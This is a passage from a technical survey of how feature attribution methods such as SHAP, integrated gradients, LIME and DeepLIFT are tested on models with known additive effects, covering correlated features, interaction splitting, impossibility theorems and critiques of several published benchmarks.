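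A network that classifies pupils usually computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Sarpong and Commey define attributions on the score before this conversion, and *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard approach for SHAP. If a network has one score for "pass" and another for "fail", the log-odds of passing are the "pass" score minus the "fail" score. Explaining the "pass" score alone is not enough, because a network could add any function of study time to both scores without changing any probability.

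### Correlated features and conditional Shapley values

The observational, or conditional, Shapley value does not generally recover additive effects. It fails to do so, for example, for the model f = x₁, which does not depend on x₂, when both features are standard normal with nonzero correlation ρ.

If x₂ comes first, the expected prediction moves from 0 to ρx₂, because x₂ helps to predict x₁. Revealing x₁ then moves it from ρx₂ to x₁. If x₁ comes first, the prediction moves straight to x₁, and x₂ adds nothing. The averages over the two orders are

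φ₁ = x₁ − ρx₂/2

φ₂ = ρx₂/2

With a correlation of 0.8 and an input of (0, 2), the scores are −0.8 and +0.8. Both additive effects are zero, because x₁ is at its average and the model does not use x₂.

A regression of the prediction on x₂ alone gives x₂ a slope of ρ, and a regression on both features gives it a slope of zero. The conditional Shapley value, ρx₂/2, lies halfway between these, so it matches neither association in the data. Averaging over many cases does not recover the effect of x₁ either, because among cases with the same x₁, the scores for x₁ average 0.68x₁ instead of x₁.

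If the model uses both features, the scores stop being curves. Bordt and von Luxburg work out the case f = x₁ + x₂, where

φ₁ = (1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂

Two cases with the same x₁ can therefore get different scores for that feature, even though the model has no interactions. Chen and colleagues simulated a similar model, x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, at the input (1, 1, 1). With independent features, the scores were 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, the formula gives x₂ a score of 2 + ρ/2 and x₃ a score of 3 − ρ/2, so both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

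Conditional scores also depend on which features are on the list. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, consider the function x₁ + x₃ with a third feature x₂ that always equals x₃. Adding x₂ to the list halves x₃'s score and leaves x₁'s unchanged, although the function is effectively the same.

Interventional Shapley values avoid all of this, but when features are correlated, they can evaluate the model at many points well outside the training data, as a scatter plot of two such features in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that conditional Shapley values also have a serious problem, because they need an additional model of how the features are related.

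Extrapolation does no harm on an exactly additive model, since the formula is the same everywhere, but it can on a network. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training case. One network might learn x₁ + x₂ and another 2x₁. Their predictions agree on all the data, but if the features have means of zero, the interventional scores are (x₁, x₂) for the first network and (2x₁, 0) for the second. Both sets of scores describe their networks correctly. Günther and colleagues use data on a diagonal line to make the general point that changing a function away from the data can change its SHAP values without changing any prediction on the data. A network trained on additive data with strongly correlated features may therefore have correct attributions that are far from the additive effects.

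### How methods divide an interaction

*Functional ANOVA* (analysis of variance) extends the idea of an additive model to any function. It splits the function into an average, a main effect for each feature, an interaction for each pair, and so on up to one term for all features together. For independent features the first terms are

f_∅ = E[F]

f_j(x_j) = E[F | x_j] − f_∅

f_jk(x_j, x_k) = E[F | x_j, x_k] − f_j(x_j) − f_k(x_k) − f_∅

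Each interaction averages to zero over any one of its features, so it contains nothing that a single-feature curve could have expressed.

Consider three independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and the function

F = 2x₁ + 3x₂² + 4x₁x₃

The function 2x₁ + 3x₂² + 4x₁x₃ has an average of 3, because x₂² averages 1. The main effects are 2x₁ for the first feature, 3x₂² − 3 for the second and zero for the third, and the only interaction is 4x₁x₃. At the input (1, 1, 1), the function equals 9, the sum of the average (3), the main effect of x₁ (2) and the interaction (4).

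| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0, 0) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Centred main effect | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All twelve numbers are correct. The Shapley values divide the interaction of 4 equally between x₁ and x₃. Integrated gradients do the same here. They differ from the Shapley values on x₂ only because 3x₂² is 0 at their baseline but 3 on average. The gradients are the slopes 2 + 4x₃, 6x₂ and 4x₁.

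If the reference were a GAM with a band of 2 ± 0.5 at x₁ = 1, the tester would reject a correct Shapley value of 4. The zero for x₂ is just as easy to misread. It means that 3x₂² equals its average at x₂ = 1, even though the function is rising steeply there, as the gradient shows.

Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem gives the general rule. For any model and any input, the Shapley value of feature j is

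φ_j = f_j + ½ Σ f_jk + ⅓ Σ f_jkl + … + (1/p) f_{1…p}

where the sums run over all pairs, triples and larger groups that include j. Every interaction is shared equally among its features. They call the underlying decomposition the *Shapley-GAM*. For interventional Shapley values its main effects are the centred partial dependence curves, and with independent features it coincides with functional ANOVA.

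Shapley values divide an interaction equally among the features involved, but other methods may divide it differently. For the term x₁²x₃, with a baseline of zero and an input of x₁ = x₃ = 1, integrated gradients give two thirds to x₁ and one third to x₃, while Shapley values give half to each.

The theorem also shows how to recover the main effect. In the example, φ₁ = 2x₁ + 2x₁x₃. Averaging over x₃ with x₁ held fixed removes the second term and leaves 2x₁. The same works for any function of independent features, because every interaction averages to zero. For a model with interactions, a tester should therefore compare a GAM's curve with the *average* score at each value of a feature.

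This also fails when the features are correlated. If x₁ and x₃ are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the interventional scores for x₁ average 2x₁ + x₁² − 1 at each value of x₁. A plot of these scores would show a bend that does not come from the main effect. Averaging the scores over the overall distribution of x₃ instead, including combinations with x₁ that are rare in the data, gives the straight line 2x₁ up to a constant.

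Main effects depend on the distribution of the features. If x₃ had a mean of 1 instead of 0, the main effect of x₁ in the same function would be 6x₁, three times as steep. Herren and colleagues identify the choice of feature distribution as a main difficulty in approximating SHAP.

For dependent features, statisticians have generalised functional ANOVA by requiring each interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. An exactly additive function already meets this condition, so its main effects are still the f_j. For other functions, the decomposition has no general closed form. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) derive one for features with a finite number of categories in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*. The decomposition is unique when every combination of categories can occur. Solving for all the terms is feasible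 up to about 10,000 combinations, a limit that four features with ten categories each already reach.

### Can Shapley values show that a model is additive?

Compare F with the additive function

G = 3 + 4x₁ + 2x₃

F and G both average 3, equal 9 at (1, 1, 1), and have Shapley values of 4, 0 and 2 there. But the main effect of x₁ is 2 in F and 4 in G. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that individual Shapley values cannot show whether a model consists of main effects or complex interactions.

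Scores at several inputs can show whether a model has an interaction. At (1, 1, −1), the score for x₁ is 0 in F but still 4 in G. If a feature's interventional score varies between inputs with the same value of that feature, the model has an interaction. If no feature's score varies this way, the model must be additive, because the scores at each input add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

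In practice the scores are estimates, and estimation error can look like an interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg decomposed a nearest-neighbour classifier on census data about travel. When they used 500 rows to estimate each expected prediction, the main effects were already precise, but interactions of four and five features appeared, and some of these vanished with 5,000 rows. Using all 133,549 rows changed little more.

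One way to separate the effects at a single input is to give interactions their own scores. Bordt and von Luxburg define *n-Shapley values*, which score every group of up to n features. If the model has no interactions among more than n features, these values recover all of its terms. With n = 2, the scores for F at (1, 1, 1) are 2, 0 and 0 for the features and 4 for the pair x₁ and x₃. The direct computation evaluates every subset of the features, so the number of evaluations doubles with each added feature. Models such as random forests may also use interactions among many more features, which are hard to estimate.

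Sivill and Flach instead group interacting features and give each group a single score. They motivate this with the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1). If the features are independent with mean zero, each has a Shapley value of 1, although a small change in x₂ or x₃ moves the output twice as much as the same change in x₁. Applied to F, their method would give 6 to the group of x₁ and x₃ and 0 to x₂. This avoids dividing the interaction arbitrarily, but it merges the interaction with the main effect of x₁, and the main effect is the part one could check against a GAM's curve.

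### The impossibility theorems

People often use the scores for one input to judge what would happen if a feature changed slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can be no better than guessing. Their theorems cover every method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline distribution.
- *Linearity*: on an additive model, the score of feature j is the score that the method would give to the curve f_j alone.

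SHAP satisfies both linearity and completeness, and so do integrated gradients on sufficiently smooth models. These two properties imply the identity at the start of this section, because linearity lets each curve be scored separately and completeness then requires the score for f_j to be f_j(x_j) minus its mean. Any method guaranteed to recover additive effects in this way is therefore also subject to the theorems.

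The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around the input, and that the baseline distribution includes some values outside the neighbourhood of interest. The second is that the class of possible models contains models with any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood and piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Networks of moderate size with the common ReLU activation are piecewise linear, and they satisfy the second assumption when the behaviour of interest is also piecewise linear.

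Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any number φ, there is a model that behaves this way and for which the feature's score is φ. So no rule based on the score can reliably distinguish between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. The worst-case rate at which a rule correctly identifies rising models and the corresponding rate for falling models add up to at most 1, which a coin flip achieves.

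A score can have the opposite sign from the slope because it measures the height of a curve relative to its average, and bending the curve far from the point being explained can shift that average. Take the one-feature model x² − x, and suppose that x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6. At x = 1 the slope is 1, but the score is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. Bilodeau and colleagues study the family axⁿ − x at the same point, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and the average of xⁿ between 0.5 and 1. The score and slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of these models.

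Knowing that the model is additive does not help when the attribution score is for a single input. The one-feature models above are trivially additive, and the models in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof are sums of single-feature curves. Limiting the model's steepness does not help either, unless the limit is strict enough to exclude these models.

With scores at two values of the feature, additivity helps a great deal. The unknown average cancels:

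φ_j(x_j) − φ_j(x′_j) = f_j(x_j) − f_j(x′_j)

In an additive model, if a pupil with four hours of study has a score of +0.5 and one with seven hours has +1.5, then raising any pupil's study time from four to seven hours raises the prediction by exactly one point. In a model with interactions, the change may depend on the pupil's other features. The theorems therefore don't rule out comparing a whole curve of scores with a component function, but they argue strongly against treating one score as a slope, or a score of zero as proof that a feature does not matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that inferred that some eligibility criteria did not matter because their Shapley values were close to zero.

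The theorems concern what one can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarise the theorems as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They measured how well the attributions predicted whether raising a feature by up to 10% of its range would give a higher average output than lowering it by as much, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and related local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, as expected for a question about slopes. The experiment did not test whether the SHAP values were accurate measures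 of height.

For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly. Suppose the model's slope never exceeds 1, and the question is whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, if only one feature changes, five random evaluations detect such an effect 92% of the time. If ten features change together, a similar detection rate requires about 20,000 evaluations, because the effect may appear only for a particular combination. In an additive model, each feature's effect doesn't depend on the others, so a tester can examine the features one at a time.

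Günther and colleagues reach a related conclusion by asking how much an explanation reveals about the model. They call an explanation *informative* if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that are still possible once the prediction is known. They measure complexity by how well the models in the set can fit random labels. They prove that the SHAP values for one input are never informative about an additive model whose curves are decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values fix each curve's height, relative to its average, at a single point, and a deep tree can match that height with a tiny leaf while taking almost any shape elsewhere.

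SHAP values do become informative for single decision trees of limited depth, and for functions that are constant within the cells of a known grid. An EBM is an additive function on such a grid. If every feature has ten bins, ten inputs can cover every bin of every feature. The exact SHAP values of those inputs give the height of every curve in every bin, and together with the average prediction they determine the whole model.

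## Tests on models whose effects are written into them

An additive model's formula determines the correct attribution scores in advance. Running an attribution method on the model tests whether the software computes those scores accurately. If no theorem guarantees that the method will produce the correct scores, the test also shows how close it comes.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested five methods: partial dependence, Kernel SHAP, SHAPR, LIME and MAPLE. Kernel SHAP and SHAPR both estimate Shapley values. Kernel SHAP estimates the interventional version from a sample of feature subsets, while SHAPR estimates the conditional version. LIME makes many randomly altered copies of the input and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. MAPLE also fits a local linear model, but takes its weights from a random forest.

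They ran these methods on 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features. They also fitted GAMs and additive networks to three real datasets: house prices in Boston, reoffending in Florida (COMPAS), and repayment of home-equity loans (FICO). Finally, they trained a small image network to tell apart four handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with the images shrunk to 12 by 10 pixels.

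### Matching scores to terms

A model's terms and a method's scores do not always correspond one to one. Suppose the school's model has curves for study hours, absences and sleep, plus a joint function of hours and absences. Carmichael and Scheirer wrote the MatchEffects algorithm for this problem. It links each term to every score that shares a feature with it, then puts linked terms and scores in the same group. Sleep gets its own group. Hours and absences share one, so the algorithm compares the sum of their two scores with the sum of their two curves and the joint function.

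Larger groups make the test easier. If a single term used every feature, any set of scores with the right total would count as perfect. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore report how closely the terms and scores overlap, on a scale where 1 means every term uses a single feature. For SHAP the overlap was 0.98 on the Boston data and 0.97 on COMPAS, so those models were almost purely additive. It was 0.66 on FICO. In the image network it was 0.5, because each term used a pair of neighbouring pixels, and swapping the scores of the two pixels in every pair would not have changed the result.

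The error measure is the *cosine distance*, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vector of true contributions and the vector of scores. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Only the proportions matter, so scores that are all half the correct size still give a distance of 0.

| Model | SHAP | SHAPR | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE |
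|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 |
| Boston, network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.000 | – | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 |
| COMPAS, network | 0.001 | – | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 |
| FICO, GAM | 0.003 | – | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| FICO, network | 0.001 | – | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 |
| MNIST, network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 |

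(Carmichael and Scheirer did not run SHAPR on datasets with categorical features.)

SHAP did far better than the other methods on every model. SHAPR did worse, which Carmichael and Scheirer find surprising. However, SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values, and when features are correlated, these differ from the model's terms even if computed perfectly. The result for partial dependence is harder to explain, because centred partial dependence should recover every curve of an additive model.

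### Why partial dependence did badly

The appendix points to a likely cause. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average of the true contributions back to SHAP and SHAPR scores to make them comparable with the model's terms. For partial dependence, they use the height of the curve at the feature's value, which includes the average prediction, and they describe no adjustment.

For the pupil who studies seven hours and misses twenty days, the true effects are +1.5 and −1.5. The uncentred partial dependence values are 12.5 and 9.5, because each includes the school average of 11. The cosine distance between the two pairs is 0.86, even though both curves have exactly the right shape. Carmichael and Scheirer observe that some of the estimated curves had the right shape but the wrong height.

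This may not be the whole explanation. The data were standardised before training, and if that included the house prices, the average prediction on the Boston data was close to zero. The heights could still be off, because the parts of an additive network need not each average zero. On COMPAS and FICO, the scales may also differ, if the software averaged probabilities while the GAM's terms were in log-odds.

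The correction for SHAP also adds part of the correct answer to SHAP's scores. Suppose an additive network predicts a grade of 11 for the pupil by adding 21.5 for study and −10.5 for absences, and these two terms average 20 and −9 over all pupils. The centred effects are still +1.5 and −1.5. If a method gets both signs wrong and returns −1.5 and +1.5, adding back the true averages turns its scores into 18.5 and −7.5. Their cosine distance from the true terms is 0.002, which is well within the range of SHAP's results in the table.

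On the Boston data, SHAP's success is probably genuine, because SHAPR received the same correction and its errors were still more than a hundred times as large. SHAP's tiny errors on COMPAS and FICO are weaker evidence, since there is no comparison with SHAPR on those datasets. Carmichael and Scheirer also looked at single curves, including the Boston network's curve for a variable derived from the share of Black residents. For that curve, each method's error divided by the interquartile range of the true contributions was 0.13 for SHAP, 1.68 for SHAPR, 3.04 for LIME and 3.59 for MAPLE.

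LIME and MAPLE return slopes, which Carmichael and Scheirer multiply by the feature's value to get a contribution. At 5.5 hours of study, the school's curve has a slope of a third of a point per hour, so even a perfect local line would give 5.5 × 0.33 = 1.8, while the true component is +1.0. The product and the true component generally agree only if the curve is a straight line through zero. Some of the error in the table therefore comes from comparing different quantities, although this doesn't make LIME's slopes any more useful to someone who wants contributions.

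Scores can add up to the prediction even when the individual scores are wrong, so they also need to be compared one by one. For the same pupil, scores of zero for both features give the correct total of 11. Carmichael and Scheirer ranked the methods twice, once by how well their totals matched the model's output and once by how well their scores matched its terms. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 across the seven models.

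### Errors that grow with interactions

On the random formulas, the methods' errors generally grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP again had the lowest errors. The comparison is uneven, because SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas, partial dependence for 82%, MAPLE for 80%, SHAPR for 40% and LIME for 39%. The remaining attempts failed because an altered input was invalid (the logarithm of a negative number, for example) or because the computation ran out of time or memory. LIME appeared to improve as features were added, but only because the large formulas it could handle were the simpler ones.

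MatchEffects tests only whether a method's total for a group of interacting features is right, not how the method divides the interaction among them, so its results don't show that Shapley values handle interactions badly. If study hours and absences interact only with each other, their exact interventional Shapley values always sum to the group's terms minus the average of those terms. After the correction, exact Shapley values would have zero error on every formula, however complicated.

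SHAP's growing error must therefore come from the estimates. A model with 1,024 features has 2¹⁰²⁴ subsets, of which Kernel SHAP can try only a minute fraction. Some formulas also have unstable averages. One of them is

x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁

Only two features affect the output here, so their scores should add up to the output minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer nevertheless report an average cosine distance of 0.49 for SHAP. The errors grow sharply as one of the features approaches zero, where parts of the formula become extremely large.

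On the Boston data, SHAPR may have estimated conditional Shapley values accurately and still been wrong, because the correct answers were interventional values. This can't explain its errors on the random formulas. Carmichael and Scheirer drew the formulas' features independently, which makes the two kinds of value equal, so SHAPR must have estimated them poorly.

### Linear and logistic regression

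Linear regression is the simplest additive model, but it is still possible to get the answer key wrong. Carmichael and Scheirer criticise two earlier studies for using the regression weights themselves as the correct scores, since a weight is a slope and SHAP returns contributions. Multiplying each weight by the feature's value is better, but the product still has to be centred:

φ_j = w_j (x_j − x̄_j)

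where w_j is the weight and x̄_j the feature's average. If the tester has standardised the features, the averages are zero and centring makes no difference. The columns of zeros and ones that encode categories are often left as they are, however, and their averages are not zero.

Suppose a logistic regression adds 2 to the log-odds of passing if a pupil has a tutor, and 30% of pupils have one. For a pupil without a tutor, the uncentred key (weight times value) gives tutoring a contribution of 0, while its Shapley value is 2 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.6. If study time contributes +0.4 by both measures, it ranks above tutoring in the uncentred key but below it in SHAP, by absolute size. A test that uses rank correlation to compare SHAP with the key would count this difference as an error. A categorical feature with 20 possible values becomes 20 yes-or-no columns like the tutoring one, and 19 of them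 have an uncentred contribution of 0 for any given pupil. Adding categorical features can therefore lower SHAP's measured accuracy even when its values are correct.

LIME should do well on linear regression, because a straight line fitted anywhere on a linear model has the model's weights, apart from any shrinkage that LIME's settings introduce. The same holds for logistic regression only if LIME explains the log-odds, because the slopes on the probability scale vary from pupil to pupil.

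### A benchmark built from similar cases

In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues propose a benchmark for models that are not additive. They sorted records of European flights in 2019 into six clusters and generated 180,000 artificial flights by slightly altering real ones. They then trained XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, to predict take-off delays.

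The benchmark's scores come from a second model, which predicts a flight's delay by averaging the three most similar flights. It judges similarity by a distance in which each feature is weighted by its overall importance in XGBoost. To divide the prediction ŷ among the features, Islam and colleagues multiply each feature's value x_j by its importance ω_j and rescale the products so that they add up to ŷ:

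φ_j = ŷ × x_j ω_j / Σ x_k ω_k

This formula gives contributions that add up to the prediction, but they are not the effects of the features in either model. If study hours have an importance of 0.6 and absences 0.4, then for the pupil with seven hours, twenty absences and a predicted grade of 11, the formula gives +3.8 for study and +7.2 for absences, although absences lower the grade. If the school counted absences in weeks of five days, the contributions would be +8.0 and +3.0.

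Islam and colleagues argue that the benchmark is aligned with XGBoost because the two models' predictions never differed by more than 1.22 minutes. However, models can make the same predictions on all the data and still use the features differently, as the networks that had learned x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ did.

SHAP came slightly closer to the benchmark than LIME did. On a measure of ranking agreement with a maximum of 1, SHAP averaged 0.852 and LIME 0.844, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 across flights. SHAP's top five features were the same as the benchmark's, in a different order, and LIME's top five included three of them.

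In a separate check that did not depend on the benchmark's scores, Islam and colleagues multiplied individual features by two to six and recorded how much XGBoost's prediction changed. Changing SHAP's top five features moved the prediction by 27% on average, and changing its bottom five moved it by 16%. For LIME the figures were 21% and 18%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This favours SHAP, although multiplying a feature by six may produce a flight unlike any in the data. The method also needs importance weights for the original features, and Islam and colleagues note that it is not defined for neural networks.

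### Networks built by hand

Researchers can also know a network's effects by choosing its weights instead of training it. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built a collection of such networks, each with one simple behaviour. They compare these networks to unit tests in software engineering, which check one small function at a time.

Most neural networks are made of units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs. Two of these units can reproduce a straight line, because 2 × max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, −x) equals 2x for every x. A unit that outputs max(0, x − 1000c) can switch a feature off. If c is 0, it outputs any positive x unchanged, and if c is 1, it outputs zero for any x up to 1,000.

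Lee and colleagues build networks by hand because many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. If the answer key comes from the data alone, a mismatch between the key and the attributions may therefore come from the network, as in design B. With a hand-built network, the mismatch must come from an error in the attribution method or the key.

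They tested the methods on 1,000 inputs per network and repeated each test five times. The table gives the mean squared error for four of the behaviours. DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit with its activity at a baseline and passes the differences back to the inputs. Input × gradient multiplies each feature's value by its gradient. Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values.

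| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interaction | Meaningful zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 |

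Every method in the table passed on the weighted sum, which is purely additive. For cancelling features and for interactions, the results depend on how the key divides the joint effect of two features. Lee and colleagues compute these two keys by resetting the paired features to zero, one after the other. In the interaction test, a switch c determines the weight of x. If the weight is 1 when c is 0 and 3 when c is 1, the output for x = 2 and c = 1 is 6. Lee and colleagues reset x first, which takes the output to 0, so their key gives 6 to x and 0 to c. Resetting c first would give 2 to x and 4 to c. Shapley values average the two orders, giving 4 to x and 2 to c. Exact Shapley values would therefore fail this test, but only because the key uses a different convention.

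For cancelling features, Lee and colleagues use the other order. If x would add 5 points and c cancels it, the key gives +5 to x and −5 to c. The Shapley values are +2.5 and −2.5. Gradient-based methods return zero for both, because the unit that carries x is switched off and so has zero slope. Returning zeros is a more serious failure, since a user would never learn that x had an effect to cancel. Measured against the key, Shapley values should have a quarter of the squared error of the gradient-based methods, and the reported figures, 0.055 and 0.175, are roughly in that ratio.

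Kernel SHAP's error of 0.470 on the same test needs another explanation, because Kernel SHAP estimates the same quantity as Shapley sampling. Lee and colleagues attribute the error to Kernel SHAP's use of a linear model to explain a nonlinear function. But Lundberg and Lee designed that linear fit to return the exact Shapley values, even for nonlinear functions, if it includes every subset of the features. The test's 20 features have about a million subsets, so the error more likely comes from sampling too few of them.

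The test for meaningful zeros has a flawed answer key. Lee and colleagues motivate the test with a heart rate of zero, which is highly informative and should get a nonzero score. But their published formula defines the correct score as the change in output when the feature is reset to zero. That change is always zero for a feature that is already zero, so the answer key contradicts the purpose of the test.

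The benchmark's clearest success was finding a problem in Captum, a widely used software library. In one classification network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the correct attributions for these features are zero. Captum's implementation of DeepLIFT had an average squared error of 62.9 on them. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that the original method applies to the class scores but Captum applied to the probabilities. Applying the step to the class scores reduced the error to zero.

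### What a pass or a failure shows

Failing on an additive model counts against a method if the answer key and the method use the same baseline, scale and definition of contribution. Several of the failures above don't meet that condition. Those that do, such as SHAPR's failure on the random formulas, are informative because the task was easy.

Passing such a test shows much less. One method resets each feature in turn to a reference value and records how far the prediction falls. Its scores are exactly right, relative to that reference, on any additive model, so no test on purely additive models can reveal how it fails when features interact. For example, a network might add two points to a pupil's predicted grade if the pupil has a tutor or attends the study club, but no more for doing both. For a pupil who does both, resetting either feature alone changes nothing, so each gets a score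 of zero although together they are worth two points.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, an earlier version of their study, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) acknowledge that their test can identify poor methods but cannot prove a method faithful for all models. Their later tests include interactions but add up the scores within each group, so a method could assign an entire interaction to the wrong feature in that group and still pass.

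Hand-built networks can test how attribution methods divide interactions among features, but the results can depend on how the network was built. On the hand-built interaction network, integrated gradients had no error and Shapley sampling had an error of 0.073. When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same task, the error was 0.084 for integrated gradients and 0.074 for Shapley sampling. Integrated gradients evaluates the network with the switch set to values between 0 and 1, which never occur in the data, and a trained network may behave differently there from a hand-built one. Shapley sampling uses only the values 0 and 1, and its error hardly changed.

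The result was the opposite for cancelling features, where the error of integrated gradients fell from 0.175 on the hand-built networks to 0.060 on the trained ones, even though the trained networks had not learned the task perfectly. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients are zero. If so, the weakness of gradient-based methods found in the hand-built test is real, but it matters less in networks that people train than the test suggested.

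## Tests on networks trained on data with known effects

Tests on trained networks are closer to practice than tests on hand-built ones, but their results are harder to interpret. In design B, a poor score can come from a flaw in the network, the attribution method or the answer key.

### Koenen and Wright's simulation

The closest existing test is the main simulation by Koenen and Wright, which extends their four-feature example to an additive process with 12 independent features:

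Y = β₀ + β₁g(X₁) + … + β₁₂g(X₁₂) + noise

The function g sets the type of effect, which is the same for all 12 features. Koenen and Wright used a straight line, a piecewise linear curve and a curve with jumps. They also tested 12 categorical features, each with 4 or 12 levels whose effects were evenly spaced from −1 to 1. In each setting, they generated data and trained a network 200 times, and computed attributions for 1,000 new cases each time. For each feature, they then correlated the 1,000 attributions with the true contributions β_j g(x_j).

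They sorted the attribution methods into four groups:

- *Gradients*, including SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input.
- *Methods with a built-in baseline*, usually zero. These include input × gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer according to fixed rules.
- *Methods with a chosen baseline*, namely integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.
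- *Shapley-based methods*, which average integrated gradients or DeepLIFT over many baselines from the data and so approximate Shapley values.

The Shapley-based methods followed the true effects closely for every type of effect, as did the methods with a chosen baseline, provided the baseline was each feature's mean. Input × gradient did well on linear effects but much worse on the other types. The correlations for gradients varied widely around zero.

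Gradients could hardly have correlated better with the contributions, because a straight line has the same slope for every case. For the curve x², with x symmetric around zero, the slope is 2x, which has zero correlation with x². For categorical features, the correlations were even negative. Koenen and Wright suspect that the networks behave oddly around the codes 0 and 1, where gradients depend on values that never occur in the data.

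*Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) describes an earlier test on a network trained on a sum of single-feature functions. Integrated gradients, one version of LRP and a method that resets one feature at a time closely matched the true contributions. Gradients measured sensitivity instead. Input × gradient was also among the best methods, though this conclusion is limited to that set-up.

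### Scaling, encoding and the baseline

Koenen and Wright repeated the test with numerical features prepared in three ways: left unchanged, standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, or divided by their largest absolute value. The choice made little difference to the networks' accuracy. With straight-line effects, for example, the networks explained 91% or 92% of the variance in new data each time.

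The attributions changed much more. Methods with a baseline of zero did well on standardised features, whose average is zero, but were less accurate and less stable with the other two preparations, especially when the effects were nonlinear. Using the feature means as the baseline largely solved the problem for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

In an exactly additive network, changing the baseline shifts all of a feature's integrated gradients by the same amount, so their correlation with the true effects stays the same. If the correlation falls when the baseline changes, either the network has learned interactions that are not in the data or the software has computed the integral inaccurately (Koenen and Wright used 50 samples). Both are more likely when the baseline is far from most of the data.

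For categorical features, Koenen and Wright compared four encodings: one integer per level, a column of zeros and ones for each level (one-hot), the same with one column fewer (dummy), and the digits of a binary number. The encoding also affected how well the networks learned. With 12 levels, the networks explained 48% of the variance with one-hot encoding, 42% with binary, and 37% with integer or dummy encoding. A lower correlation under dummy encoding may therefore mean only that the network learned less. Koenen and Wright recommend standardising numerical features and using one-hot encoding for categories.

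They also argue that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods. In their four-feature example, X₂ has a mean of 2 and a true effect equal to its value. For a case with X₂ = 2, a zero baseline gives a score of about 2 and the mean baseline gives about 0. The scores from the two baselines are almost perfectly correlated across cases, but they rank X₂ very differently in this case.

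### Telling relevant features from irrelevant ones

Gradients did much better in another of Koenen and Wright's tests. The test used 20 simulated features, only ten of which had an effect, and treated the ten features with the largest absolute scores in each case as the ones a method had identified as relevant. Gradients identified the relevant features almost perfectly when effects were linear, even with little training data. For nonlinear effects, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did well with little data, but the Shapley-based methods did better with more. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the mean baseline were clearly weaker, although they had tracked the size of the effects well.

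A relevant feature often contributes almost nothing to a particular prediction. If a feature follows a standard normal distribution and has a linear effect with a slope of 1, its correct contribution lies between −0.1 and 0.1 in 8% of cases. Small errors in the network can easily give an irrelevant feature a larger score. The gradient is close to 1 in every case, so this test favors methods that measure slopes and can count a correct contribution as a mistake.

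### What the correlations leave out

Errors of scale and offset do not affect a correlation. If a network has learned only a fifth of each effect (for example, a drop of 0.3 points instead of 1.5 for twenty absences), its correct SHAP scores still have a correlation of 1 with the true effects, even if they lie far outside a confidence band.

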